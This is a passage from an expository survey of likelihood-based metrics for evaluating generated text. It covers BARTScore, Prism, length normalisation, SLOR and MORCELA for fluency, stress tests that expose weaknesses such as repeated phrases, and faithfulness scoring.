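| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | 8 | −4.59 | −0.57 |
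| Jason will go to school at the University of Madrid. | 12 | −11.89 | −0.99 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | 11 | −11.69 | −1.06 |
| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | 9 | −12.90 | −1.43 |

The good paraphrase ranks second, well ahead of the candidates with the wrong tense, the wrong city and the missing words. The word "Berlin" has a log-probability of −10.34, while "attended" has −2.01. The bad grammar in the last row lowers the average more than either error of meaning does.

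Prism's final score with a reference is the average of the two directions, because Thompson and Post noticed that the model gives a lower score to a candidate that adds information than to one that drops it. Yuan and colleagues adopted this average as their F score. Prism can also score a translation from the foreign source sentence. For this, Thompson and Post use only the probability of the translation given the source, since the reverse probability added nothing useful on their development data.

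A human reference seems to make up for a scoring model that translates worse than the systems it grades. Prism's model was 6.8 BLEU points behind the best system for English to German and about 19 behind for Chinese to English, but with references it still matched or beat every earlier metric at ranking individual translations in these pairs. References helped in every language pair except German to Czech, the only one where Prism's model translated better than the systems it graded.

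Yuan and colleagues say BARTScore differs from Prism in three ways. It doesn't require the two texts to mean the same thing, because a summary isn't a paraphrase of its article. It uses an existing model instead of training one, and it adds short phrases to steer the model. Its scope also differs, since Yuan and colleagues tested it only on English output.

Using an existing model saves a great deal of work, but its scores may agree less well with human judgments. Thompson and Post had already tried scoring with mBART, a multilingual relative of BART that also learned by restoring damaged text. On 11 language pairs with a target other than English, mBART agreed with human judgments less well than Prism on all but English to Gujarati, a language missing from Prism's training data. For English to Czech, its Kendall correlation was 0.345, against 0.582 for Prism. Plain BART also did worse than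 Prism on translations into English, averaging 0.281 against 0.326 in tests by Yuan and colleagues.

### The effect of length

A sum of log-probabilities favours short texts, and averaging over tokens can reverse the ranking. For two of the Madrid sentences, it does. The Berlin sentence has a slightly higher sum than the one with "will go", but the "will go" sentence has a higher average because its sum is divided by one more token.

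Thompson and Post tried both and found that the average agreed slightly better with human ratings, so Prism uses it. The BARTScore formula doesn't specify which to use, because equal weights could be 1 for every token or 1/m for a text of m tokens. The program that Yuan and colleagues released, *bart_score.py*, averages the log-probabilities over the tokens in the scored text. Their formula for added phrases also divides by length. Some later papers nevertheless define BARTScore as a plain sum, including *DiffScore* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a rival metric. An implementation based on that definition can rank candidates of different lengths differently from the released program.

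Dividing the score by length doesn't change how candidates for the same source rank when the reference is scored given the candidate, because they are all scored on the same reference. When the candidate is scored given the source or the reference, the candidates' lengths differ, so the ranking can change. It can also change under the F score, because dividing by length affects how much each direction contributes.

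An average has its own bias, because easily predicted tokens dilute a serious error. If the Berlin sentence continued with 11 more tokens as predictable as those in the exact copy, its average would improve from −1.06 to about −0.60, nearly level with the correct paraphrase, even though it would still put Jason's school in the wrong city. Its sum would get slightly worse. In a long summary, a single false name may barely lower the average.

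The released program also cuts both texts off at 1,024 tokens. If a summary includes a fact from the end of a long report, BART's input won't contain the passage that supports it, so BART may give the words expressing that fact a low probability even though they are correct.

### Four versions of the scorer

Yuan and colleagues tested four versions. The first is BART without fine-tuning. The second is BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail news articles and summaries, which was already available to download and is the default in *bart_score.py*.

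The third version is the CNN/DailyMail model trained for one more pass through 30,000 random pairs from ParaBank 2. The extra training took less than an hour on two consumer graphics cards, whereas training Prism took 1.3 weeks on eight data-centre cards. Thompson and Post had found that a model trained on ParaBank 2 reworded too much. Their own model, Prism, usually did better than that one, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant, so they had not shown that the rewording does much harm.

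The fourth version adds a phrase before the scored text. For example, BART might take an article as input and score "In summary, the bridge is closed". The phrase is meant to signal how the two texts are related. Yuan and colleagues started with "in summary" for scoring against a source and "in other words" for scoring against a reference, then looked up synonyms on a website. This gave them 70 phrases of the first kind and 34 of the second, including "to cut a long story short" and "videlicet". They had also tried an automatic search for phrases, but it gave worse results.

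For summaries and text generated from data, *BARTScore: Evaluating Generated Text as Text Generation* scored each candidate once with each added phrase and averaged the results. This took too much computation for the larger translation sets, so the paper searched for the single best phrase on the previous year's WMT data and found "such as". That is an odd phrase to put between two versions of a sentence, and its success suggests that the phrases don't work simply as instructions to BART. Fine-tuning and added phrases can each help or hurt, depending on the quality being scored.

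In an appendix, the BARTScore paper reports that T5 and PEGASUS, two other encoder-decoder models, did not improve on BART in the translation tests. This mostly holds for the versions fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, where BART had the highest correlation on six of the seven language pairs and PEGASUS had the highest on Russian to English. Without that fine-tuning, the smaller T5 model beat BART on five of the seven pairs.

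### What 16 wins out of 22 means

In the paper's best-known result, BARTScore outperformed existing top metrics in 16 of 22 test settings. Each setting is one quality on one dataset, or one language pair. There are seven for translation, one for REALSumm, four each for SummEval and Newsroom, three for factual correctness (Rank19 and the two parts of QAGS), and three for sentences generated from data about restaurants and hotels.

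Yuan and colleagues chose the scoring direction for each setting by rules that follow from what the human raters were judging, so the choice doesn't look like a search for the best result. REALSumm measures how much of the reference a summary covers, so they scored the reference given the candidate. For the other summary tests, they scored the candidate given the source. For translation and data-to-text, they averaged the scores in both directions between candidate and reference, as earlier work had done.

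The version of the scorer is another matter. The 16 wins belong to the family as a whole, with a different version ahead in different settings. The fourth version isn't even a fixed metric on the summary and data-to-text sets, because Yuan and colleagues added the phrases to whichever version had already performed best on that dataset. The paper doesn't list the 16 settings, but its results tables allow a count of how often each version alone beats every competing metric outright:

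| Tests | Settings | Plain BART | CNN/DailyMail | CNN/DailyMail + ParaBank 2 | Best version each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REALSumm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SummEval | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Newsroom | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rank19 and QAGS | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Data-to-text | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 7 | 12 | 12 | 15 |

The best version also ties for first place on two language pairs, Finnish to English and Kazakh to English, so the published total of 16 probably includes one of the ties. Leaving out COMET and BLEURT, which were trained on human ratings, raises the total to 19.

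A user has to pick a version before knowing the human ratings, so 12 is a more realistic figure than 16 for a single version. That is still a strong result for a metric that needs no ratings. But plain BART, the version closest to the original idea of using a pretrained model as it is, won only seven settings. Four of those were on Newsroom, where the seven systems are easy to tell apart, and all four use ratings of the same 420 summaries, so the wins are not independent.

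The baselines also varied between tests. COMET and BLEURT were included only in the translation tests, where the best version of BARTScore averaged 0.337 and COMET averaged 0.339. On most of the summarization tests, the baselines were Prism, two metrics that compare BERT vectors, and ROUGE.

Some of the margins are also smaller than the changes that repeating the tests can produce. Lai and colleagues ran BARTScore on the same seven language pairs, following the original setup, and got nearly the same average correlation, 0.342. But German to English rose from 0.238 to 0.318, and Kazakh to English fell from 0.376 to 0.307. BLEU's correlation on German to English also rose, from 0.054 in the original paper to 0.112. BLEU uses no neural model, so the data or the way of calculating the correlation probably differed between the two papers.

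### One name, several measurements

Researchers still use BARTScore in 2026 for quite different purposes, and papers often don't make clear which. Yang and colleagues checked 183 mentions of automatic metrics in 50 papers for a statement of which quality the metric was supposed to measure. One annotator found such a statement in only 21 per cent of mentions, and the other in 36 per cent. For BARTScore, the reader also needs to know the direction and the version.

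Some papers use BARTScore to test factual consistency. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, score summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and scientific papers given their sources. These sources exceed BART's 1,024-token limit, so the researchers find the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence and add some of the surrounding text to each. They score the summary sentence given each of these passages, keep the highest score, and average over the summary. The procedure follows an earlier metric, LongDocFACTScore, which *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) also describes as an effective way to handle long documents. However, if a summary sentence combines facts from two distant chapters, no single passage may fully support it.

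Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, train models to write more factual summaries. They measure factuality with AlignScore and FactCC, and use BARTScore and ROUGE to check coherence. Another paper uses BARTScore as evidence of factual consistency. Both uses have a precedent in the original BARTScore paper, which scores factuality and coherence in the same direction.

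Other papers use BARTScore to measure similarity to a reference. The *lm_polygraph.generation_metrics.bart_score module* in the LM-Polygraph software toolkit compares generated texts with correct answers. It cuts texts off at 256 tokens instead of 1,024, and its default setting, "rh", presumably means from reference to hypothesis. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (2025) describes the metric as the probability of a summary given the input article, but its formula uses the reference in place of the article. *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization* (2026) lists BARTScore next to ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT and describes it only as an unsupervised metric for generation tasks.

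The direction of conditioning can determine whether a score measures what the user wants. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026) describes a system that corrects false claims and uses BARTScore to check whether the evidence supports each correction. But its formula gives the probability of the evidence given the claim. In one example, the system changes "Exit the King is by a man" to "Exit the King is by Eugène Ionesco". According to the evidence, the work is a play by Ionesco, written in French in 1962. The evidence fully supports the correction, but BART can't predict "French" or "1962" from it, so those words lower its score. A longer correction that included the date and an invented detail could score higher. The formula therefore measures how much of the evidence the claim covers. The probability of the claim given the evidence would be closer to a measure of whether the evidence supports the claim.

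In describing BARTScore, Lai and colleagues include two directions that are not among the original four. One scores the candidate without the source, to measure fluency, and the other scores the source given the candidate, to measure coverage. A phrase like "reverse BARTScore" could therefore mean the probability of the reference in one paper and the probability of the whole source document in another.

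BARTScore's sign can also cause errors. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) compares generated aviation accidents with real ones, using a fine-tuned BARTScore for the free-text descriptions. A generated accident counts as realistic if it resembles at least one real accident, so the paper takes the minimum over all real accidents for both a distance measure and BARTScore. The minimum distance correctly selects the closest real accident. But a higher BARTScore means a better match, so its minimum selects the least similar accident unless the sign was reversed first.

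### Putting the scores on a scale from 0 to 1

Raw BARTScores are awkward to report. They can't be higher than 0 and have no lower limit, and a value such as −2.5 means little by itself because what counts as a good value depends on the version, the direction and the kind of text.

Mujahid and colleagues exponentiate the score, which turns the bridge example's −0.63 into 0.53. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or 1 divided by the perplexity of the candidate given its source. Exponentiating keeps individual texts in the same order, so rank correlations computed over them don't change, but Pearson correlations can.

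Exponentiating sentence scores before averaging them can, however, change which summary ranks higher. Suppose one summary has two sentences that score −1.0 each, and another has sentences that score −0.2 and −2.4. The first summary has the better raw average, −1.0 against −1.3. After exponentiation, its sentences score 0.37 each, while those of the second score 0.82 and 0.09, an average of 0.45. The second summary now scores higher, even though its low-scoring sentence may be unsupported. The order of the two steps therefore matters for metrics that average over sentences, such as the one used by Mujahid and colleagues.

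Exponentiation also compresses differences between low scores. A fall from −0.5 to −1.0 becomes a fall of 0.24, but a larger fall from −3 to −5 becomes only 0.04. Mujahid and colleagues rewrote summaries without changing their meaning and found that BARTScore dropped clearly for court judgments and stayed fairly steady for the other documents. Stability on this scale is hard to interpret without the raw scores, because a text whose exponentiated score is already close to 0 can barely fall further.

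Shi, Kazda and colleagues (2025) use a different method in *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT*, which tests a chatbot that answers chip designers' questions. They divide BART's score for the reference given itself by its score for the chatbot's answer given the reference. If the reference scores −0.5 and the answer scores −2.0, the result is 0.25. They do the same in the other direction and average the two results. They use the version of BART fine-tuned on ParaBank 2, with four added phrases such as "in other words".

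Shi and colleagues state that the result lies between 0 and 1, which requires that no answer score better than a copy of the reference, but this isn't guaranteed. Thompson and Post found that their ParaBank 2 model assigned a higher probability to its own rewording than to a copy, and the scorer here was fine-tuned on the same collection. An answer could score above 1 if BART assigned it a higher probability than a copy of the reference.

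The ratio also depends heavily on the reference's score against itself. An answer with a raw score of −1.0 gets a ratio of 0.5 if the reference scores −0.5 against itself, but 0.1 if the reference scores −0.1. Two equally probable answers to different questions can therefore get very different ratios, and the test-set average gives more weight to questions whose references are harder for BART to copy.

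Neither method makes BARTScore comparable with other metrics, although Mujahid and colleagues exponentiate its scores for that purpose. A score of 0.5 can mean different things on two metrics even if both run from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem when they combine two other metrics to produce training data. They use each metric only to decide which of two summaries of the same document is better, and keep the pair only if both metrics agree. This would also work with BARTScore, and exponentiating the scores first would not change which summary scores higher.

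## Fluency: how far probable text is well-formed text

Language models are trained mostly on text that competent people wrote, so they should assign higher probabilities to well-formed sentences than to garbled ones. Probability works well as a measure of fluency when comparing two sentences that say nearly the same thing in nearly the same words. It works less well when the texts differ in length, vocabulary or content, and some text is so predictable that its high probability suggests a problem.

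### Grammatical, acceptable and probable

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language. Nobody can observe this directly, so linguists infer it from acceptability, which is how natural the sentence seems to readers. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, point out that readers may reject a grammatical sentence because it is hard to process, or accept an ungrammatical one. Fluency ratings are acceptability judgments too, so they are also an imperfect measure of grammaticality. A sentence's probability is a separate property, the chance that a sentence drawn at random from the language would be exactly that one.

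Acceptability also depends on meaning and context. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) lists semantic and pragmatic influences, and non-linguistic ones such as sentence length. It also describes an experiment in which people's ratings of sentences varied less widely when the sentences appeared within a document than when they appeared alone. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reviews this effect and newer experiments that use images as context. A metric's correlation with fluency ratings may therefore depend on whether raters saw single sentences or whole summaries.

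A sentence can be highly acceptable to people and still very improbable. Lau and colleagues give the example of a sentence about hunting that occurs once among the nearly 5 million sentences of the British National Corpus. People rated its acceptability 3.69 out of 4, but a new corpus of the same size would almost certainly not contain it, so its probability is far below one in 5 million. A probability cut-off also cannot separate acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. A language has no limit on its number of acceptable sentences, but probabilities add up to 1, so only a finite number of sentences can reach any cut-off above zero. At most 100, for example, can have a probability of 0.01 or more.

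### Correcting for length and rare words

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of words solves the cut-off problem, because a long sentence no longer scores badly just for being long. It doesn't correct for rare words. "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second scores lower because "yak" is much less common.

To correct for both, Lau and colleagues used the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), which Pauls and Klein had proposed in 2012 for another task:

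SLOR(s) = (log p(s) − log pᵤ(s)) / |s|

Here p(s) is the model's probability for the sentence, |s| is its length, and pᵤ(s) is the product of the words' separate frequencies, as if someone had drawn each word at random without regard to the others. With invented numbers, the two sentences work out like this:

| | I saw a cat | I saw a yak |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "I saw a" | −5.00 | −5.00 |
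| Log-probability of the last word in context | −4.61 | −9.21 |
| Average per word | −2.40 | −3.55 |
| Sum of the words' separate log-frequencies | −18.21 | −22.82 |
| SLOR | 2.15 | 2.15 |

In this example, "yak" is a hundred times rarer than "cat" both in general and after "I saw a", so the correction cancels the difference exactly. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) shows that SLOR is the average pointwise mutual information between each word and the words before it. It measures how much more likely the context makes each word than it would be on its own.

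Lau and colleagues tested the correction on sentences they had machine-translated into another language and back, which introduced many kinds of errors. Paid volunteers rated the resulting sentences. The table gives the Pearson correlation between the average rating and the scores of a recurrent neural network, the strongest type of model in most of their tests. The last column gives an estimate of how well one person's ratings match everyone else's.

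| Test sentences | Log-likelihood | Average per word | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Linguists' examples | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

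SLOR beat the plain log-likelihood on all five translated sets. It did worse on the last set, 133 short sentences that linguists invented to illustrate points of syntax. On that set, simple models that use only the previous few words did better than the neural network. Lau and colleagues suggest this is because the sentences are short and usually go wrong at a single word. Machine output is more like the translated sentences, so the first five rows matter more for grading it.

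They also tried scoring a sentence by one of its least probable words, after adjusting for word frequency. On English Wikipedia, using the third-worst word gave a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.57 for SLOR. Because this score is based on the worst words, high-scoring words elsewhere in the sentence don't offset an error.

*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) applied SLOR to fluency, arguing that a sentence about Tuvalu shouldn't score lower than the same sentence about France. But SLOR subtracts the log of each word's frequency, which cancels much of the language model's penalty for any rare word, including a misspelling. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that SLOR performed poorly with its models and introduced a separate variable for the number of misspellings.

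SLOR also assumes that every model needs the same correction. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced it with a formula called MORCELA, which has two adjustable numbers:

MORCELA(s) = (log p(s) − β log pᵤ(s) + γ) / |s|

Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. Both values were fitted to human ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal and tested on held-out sentences. With the two largest Pythia models, the correlation with human ratings rose by up to 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over plain log-likelihood. The reported error reduction implies a new correlation of roughly 0.66, compared with 0.86 between two random halves of the raters.

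The fitted β was below 1 for every model, so SLOR overcorrects for word frequency, and the overcorrection grows with model size. Larger models are better at predicting rare words where they belong. If a better model gave "yak" ten times the probability in the example above, the yak sentence's SLOR would rise to 2.73, above the cat sentence's. The fitted γ was always positive, which gives short sentences a bonus and shows that dividing by length also overcorrects.

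This improvement has a drawback for a likelihood metric, because fitting β and γ requires human ratings. Tjuatja and colleagues also warn that the best values may change with larger and more varied data, and they tested only English.

### The content of a sentence affects its probability

The strongest evidence that probability tracks grammar comes from BLiMP, a collection of matched sentence pairs. Salazar and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 82.6 per cent of pairs, and that PLL under RoBERTa-large favoured it about four percentage points more often. The masked models beat GPT-2 by about ten points on two difficult kinds of pair, those testing which parts of a sentence a question can ask about and those testing words such as "ever", which need something like a negative nearby. PLL did worse than GPT-2 on quantifiers, such as "each" and "most".

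Hu and colleagues explain why such comparisons work and why they don't carry over to unmatched sentences. In their account, a speaker first has a message m to convey, then puts it into words, usually correctly but occasionally with an error. If errors have a small probability ε, the log-probabilities are approximately

log P(correct sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(same sentence with one error) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

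Within a matched pair, log P(m) is the same for both sentences and cancels, leaving only the effect of the error, but it doesn't cancel between unrelated sentences. If an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less likely, but its message is 10,000 times more common than another, the common message with the error is still ten times as probable as the rare one without. Hu and colleagues give "He went to the store herself" and "Cordelia went to the store herself" as a pair in which a model might reasonably assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence, since people write about "he" far more often than about Cordelia. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because English speakers seldom discuss more than one moon.

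Hu and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, which is more than 500 times larger. On matched pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. They then pooled all the sentences and measured how often a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one. On this measure, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. No score exceeded 0.75, whether they used plain log-likelihood, average log-likelihood per word, SLOR or two other corrections. The per-word average and SLOR did best.

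This matters for grading because candidates are rarely matched pairs. Two translations of a sentence come fairly close, since both should mean the same thing. But two summaries may include different facts, and two stories may have nothing in common, so much of the difference in their log-likelihoods will come from their content.

The theory also makes the simplifying assumption that each message has exactly one correct wording, so "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" count as different messages. In practice, equally good wordings of the same message split its probability. Suppose two messages each have a probability of 0.08, but the first has a single conventional wording and the second has eight equally good ones. The first message's wording gets the full 0.08, while each wording of the second gets 0.01. A scorer would then give the second message one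 eighth of the first's probability, whichever wording the writer chose. This is the "laptop" and "computer" problem from PLL at the scale of whole sentences, and it favours set phrases over text with many natural paraphrases. SLOR doesn't correct it, because the alternative wordings can use equally common words.

Another approach is to look for grammaticality inside the model instead of in its output probabilities. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, examined 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the final-layer vectors at the ends of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then classified new sentences by which way their vectors pointed along it. They fitted the direction on linguists' examples and tested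 it on the 67 sets of BLiMP, where it worked on 94 per cent of the sets for the best model and 13 per cent for the smallest.

To test whether the direction only separated probable from improbable sentences, Li and Kim fitted it again on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A classifier that relied on probability should then have failed, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. Directions fitted on grammar were still somewhat sensitive to meaning, since they also worked for 11 per cent of tests on other properties, such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56 per cent of tests on other points of grammar.

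On matched pairs, the internal measure did up to 13.4 points worse than probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in large ones. For fluency, these results weaken Yuan and colleagues' case for using the output layer, since grammar seems more separate from frequency and content in the vectors than in the output probabilities. It is not yet known how well the internal measure would grade candidates, because it was tested on short sentences with known errors.

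### Ratings of real summaries

Likelihood correlates at best moderately with human fluency ratings of machine summaries. On SummEval, plain BARTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.248 with fluency, and the best version reached 0.378. On Newsroom, where the systems are easier to tell apart, the correlation was 0.670.

Even the better SummEval correlation leaves most of the variation in people's rankings unexplained. This may be partly because the scores also depend on the article, so a fluent sentence gets a low score if the article makes it unlikely. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well BART's probabilities would measure fluency alone.

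### Damaging good text on purpose

Another weakness of correlations is that they reflect only the mistakes that the tested systems happen to make. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added mistakes to human-written text themselves. They recorded a metric's average score for the original text, damaged the text in a specific way, and scored it again. The metric failed if the damaged text didn't score worse. When they could vary the amount of damage, they also required the score to keep falling as the damage increased.

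For translation and summarisation, the tests used one human version as the candidate and others as references. Only the candidate was damaged, not the source or the references. For free-standing text, the tests used 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens each. This procedure needs no human ratings, because anyone can see that the damaged version is worse. It can't show how common each failure is in practice, because the damage is artificial.

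Most metrics passed most of the tests, which included dropping articles, removing prepositions and swapping neighbouring words. For ordinary errors, this supports the inference that probable text is well-formed. BARTScore failed several of these tests when it scored the reference given the candidate, which is understandable because in that direction it assigns no probabilities to the candidate's own words.

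The most striking failure involved strings of common phrases. He and colleagues collected the most frequent four-word sequences in the Wikipedia data and joined randomly chosen ones until the string was as long as a real paragraph. One such string includes "in the middle of the site of the the course of the". They scored the strings with GPT-2 large perplexity and RoBERTa large pseudo-perplexity, where lower values mean more predictable text. The bottom half of the table repeats the test with three-word phrases.

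| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | RoBERTa pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia paragraphs | 25.6 | 3.0 |
| Random strings of the 10 commonest four-word phrases | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Of the 50 commonest | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| Of the 100 commonest | 18.2 | 4.0 |
| Random strings of the 10 commonest three-word phrases | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Of the 50 commonest | 19.9 | 4.2 |
| Of the 100 commonest | 27.4 | 7.3 |

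He et al. attribute the result to the models' reliance on nearby words. When they plotted GPT-2's probabilities token by token, the high values clustered at the end of each phrase. After "in the middle", the word "of" is almost certain, whatever came earlier in the paragraph. The first word of the next phrase may be improbable, but it is only one word in four, and the predictable words outweigh it in the average. With three-word phrases, a larger share of the words are unpredictable openings, which fits their higher perplexities.

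Repetition probably also contributes. A string of 256 tokens has room for about 64 four-word phrases, so each phrase in a pool of ten appears six or seven times. With a pool of 100, most phrases appear once or not at all. The larger pool therefore better tests whether common phrases alone can make a string score above real text. GPT-2 still scores such strings higher when the phrases are four words long, while RoBERTa correctly ranks them below real text. One likely reason is that real paragraphs also become much easier to predict when the model can use the words on both sides, so stock phrases have less of an advantage.

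The problem did not appear when He and colleagues ran similar tests on translation and summarisation metrics, probably because random phrases match neither the source nor the reference. Scoring a text conditional on a source or reference offers some protection against irrelevant text, even text made of common phrases.

It offers much less protection against repetition. He et al. took good text and added 10, 20 or 30 copies of its last four words. In the BARTScore rows below, which use the version fine-tuned on news summaries, values closer to 0 are better.

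| Scorer | Undamaged | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 21.8 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| RoBERTa pseudo-perplexity | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| BARTScore, article → summary | −1.38 | −1.49 | −1.22 | −1.09 |
| BARTScore, reference → summary | −2.72 | −2.12 | −1.68 | −1.45 |
| BARTScore, summary → reference | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 | −3.25 |

The undamaged Wikipedia text scores differently here than in the phrase test, so scores should only be compared within a test. Both perplexities improve with every batch of copies. BARTScore given the article falls slightly after ten copies, as it should, but after 20 it is higher than the undamaged summary's score. The score in the last row hardly changes because BART is scoring the same reference each time.

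Once a phrase has appeared several times in a text, a model assigns it a high probability, so each new copy raises the average log-probability. Summing the log-probabilities would prevent this but would favour short summaries. SLOR would probably make matters worse, because it rewards words that are more probable in context than their general frequency suggests, and repetition raises only the probability in context.

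He et al. recommend reporting a separate measure of repetition, such as the share of four-word sequences that have already occurred in the text. In their test, this share rose from 0.7 per cent to 38 per cent with 30 copies, so it detects the repetition that improves likelihood scores. Perplexity also barely worsens when the end of a paragraph is cut off.

### Text that is too probable

These tests suggest that the lowest perplexity is the wrong target, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but it comes up only about once in 37,600 attempts. A typical sequence has around ten tails. Each sequence with ten tails is less probable than all heads, but there are so many of them that together they are far more probable. Perplexity per flip is about 1.38 for a typical sequence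 and 1.11 for all heads. Someone who saw 100 heads in a row would be right to doubt that this coin had produced them, even though no other sequence is more probable.

Human writing resembles the typical sequence in that most words are fairly predictable, but some carry new information and are not. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2020) found that searching for GPT-2's most probable continuation of a text produced dull, repetitive output that was far more probable than what people write. Choosing words at random according to the model's probabilities made the text incoherent, because it let in too many unlikely words.

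In *On the Probability–Quality Paradox in Language Generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed that good text has a log-probability close to the average for the language as a whole, and that much higher or lower values are signs of poor quality. Human quality ratings from several tasks gave this hypothesis preliminary support.

A user grading fluency could therefore compare a candidate's perplexity with that of good human text of the same kind, instead of rewarding the lowest value. The phrase strings with a perplexity of 4.5 would then look suspicious, because real paragraphs have a perplexity of 25.6. But a perplexity close to that of human text doesn't prove that a candidate is fluent, since the strings of the 100 most common three-word phrases have a perplexity of 27.4.

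### Grading diffusion models by perplexity

Research on masked diffusion language models shows the risk of relying on low perplexity. These models learn to restore text in which any share of the tokens has been hidden. To generate text, they start with every token hidden and fill in the tokens over a series of steps, often several at a time. They usually provide only a bound on a text's probability, and that bound doesn't show how readable their output is when they take few steps. Researchers therefore measure the perplexity of generated samples under another model, often GPT-2 large, and call this generative perplexity.

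A model can improve its generative perplexity by writing better or by writing with less variety. Repeated phrases within a sample lower its perplexity, as in He and colleagues' test. The metric also does not penalize a lack of variety between samples, because it scores each one separately. A model that produced the same good paragraph 1,000 times would get the same score as if it had produced it once.

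Low sample variety has distorted comparisons of generative perplexity between models. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models and Exploit Inaccurate Categorical Sampling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the apparent success of masked diffusion models to a rounding problem. The usual sampling code used 32-bit numbers, which limited the random values it could draw, so unlikely tokens came up too rarely. This made the samples less varied and lowered their generative perplexity. With 64-bit numbers, the advantage over autoregressive models disappeared.

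Researchers now often report the entropy of the samples alongside their perplexity. They count how often each token occurs in a sample and calculate −Σ p log p, where p is each token's share. A sample that cycles through four distinct tokens has an entropy of 1.39, while a sample of 256 distinct tokens has an entropy of 5.55. If two models have similar entropy, the one with the lower perplexity is more likely to be the more fluent. But entropy can't detect every failure, because it stays the same when the words of a sample are shuffled or the whole sample is repeated 1,000 times.

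Some papers add MAUVE, which compares a whole collection of samples with a collection of human texts and so can penalise a lack of variety between samples. MAUVE represents each text by a vector from a language model, and He and colleagues found that the score depends heavily on which model is used. With the default GPT-2 vectors, replacing ten tokens at the start of every text with random ones lowered the score only from 0.961 to 0.949, but doing the same at the end lowered it to 0.005. With RoBERTa vectors, replacing the tokens at the start lowered the score from 0.969 to 0.037. However, the RoBERTa version did not detect sentences in the wrong order, so He and colleagues suggest using it together with GPT-2 perplexity.

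## Faithfulness: how far text that is likely given its source is true to it

Yuan and colleagues call BARTScore's source-to-candidate direction "faithfulness". It scores a candidate by its likelihood given the source, which is the probability a model assigns to those particular words. The score therefore also depends on phrasing and on whatever the model learned from other texts. This is different from whether the source supports the candidate, meaning that nobody could consistently accept the source and reject the candidate. Using the score to check facts relies on inferring support from likelihood.

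### Why likely text is often supported

Inferring faithfulness from likelihood works best for names and numbers. Suppose an article mentions a minister called Okafor. Without the article, a model might give that surname a probability of 1 in 100,000 after "the minister,". With the article in the encoder, the probability might be 0.5, because BART learned in training to copy words from its input. This raises the log-probability from −11.5 to −0.7. An invented surname gets no such increase, so it lowers the summary's total log-probability by about 11 more than the correct one.

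The stress tests by He and colleagues support this. Besides damaging the grammar of human-written summaries, they negated sentences and swapped names, nouns and verbs. They don't list BARTScore as failing on any of these edits when it scores the summary given the article. But the damaged and undamaged summaries share most of their words, so these are easy comparisons for a likelihood scorer.

Other evidence comes from comparing a model's more and less probable summaries. Ye and colleagues compared summaries found by beam search, which looks for the most probable text, with summaries made by drawing each token at random from the model's probabilities. They graded both with AlignScore, a metric trained to detect unsupported statements. The beam-search summaries scored much higher on XSUM. BART's averaged 61.9 out of 100, against 19.2 for its random ones, and Llama 3.2's averaged 86.1, against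 67.3. But BART's second most probable summaries averaged 61.5, so probability hardly distinguished between its top two candidates.

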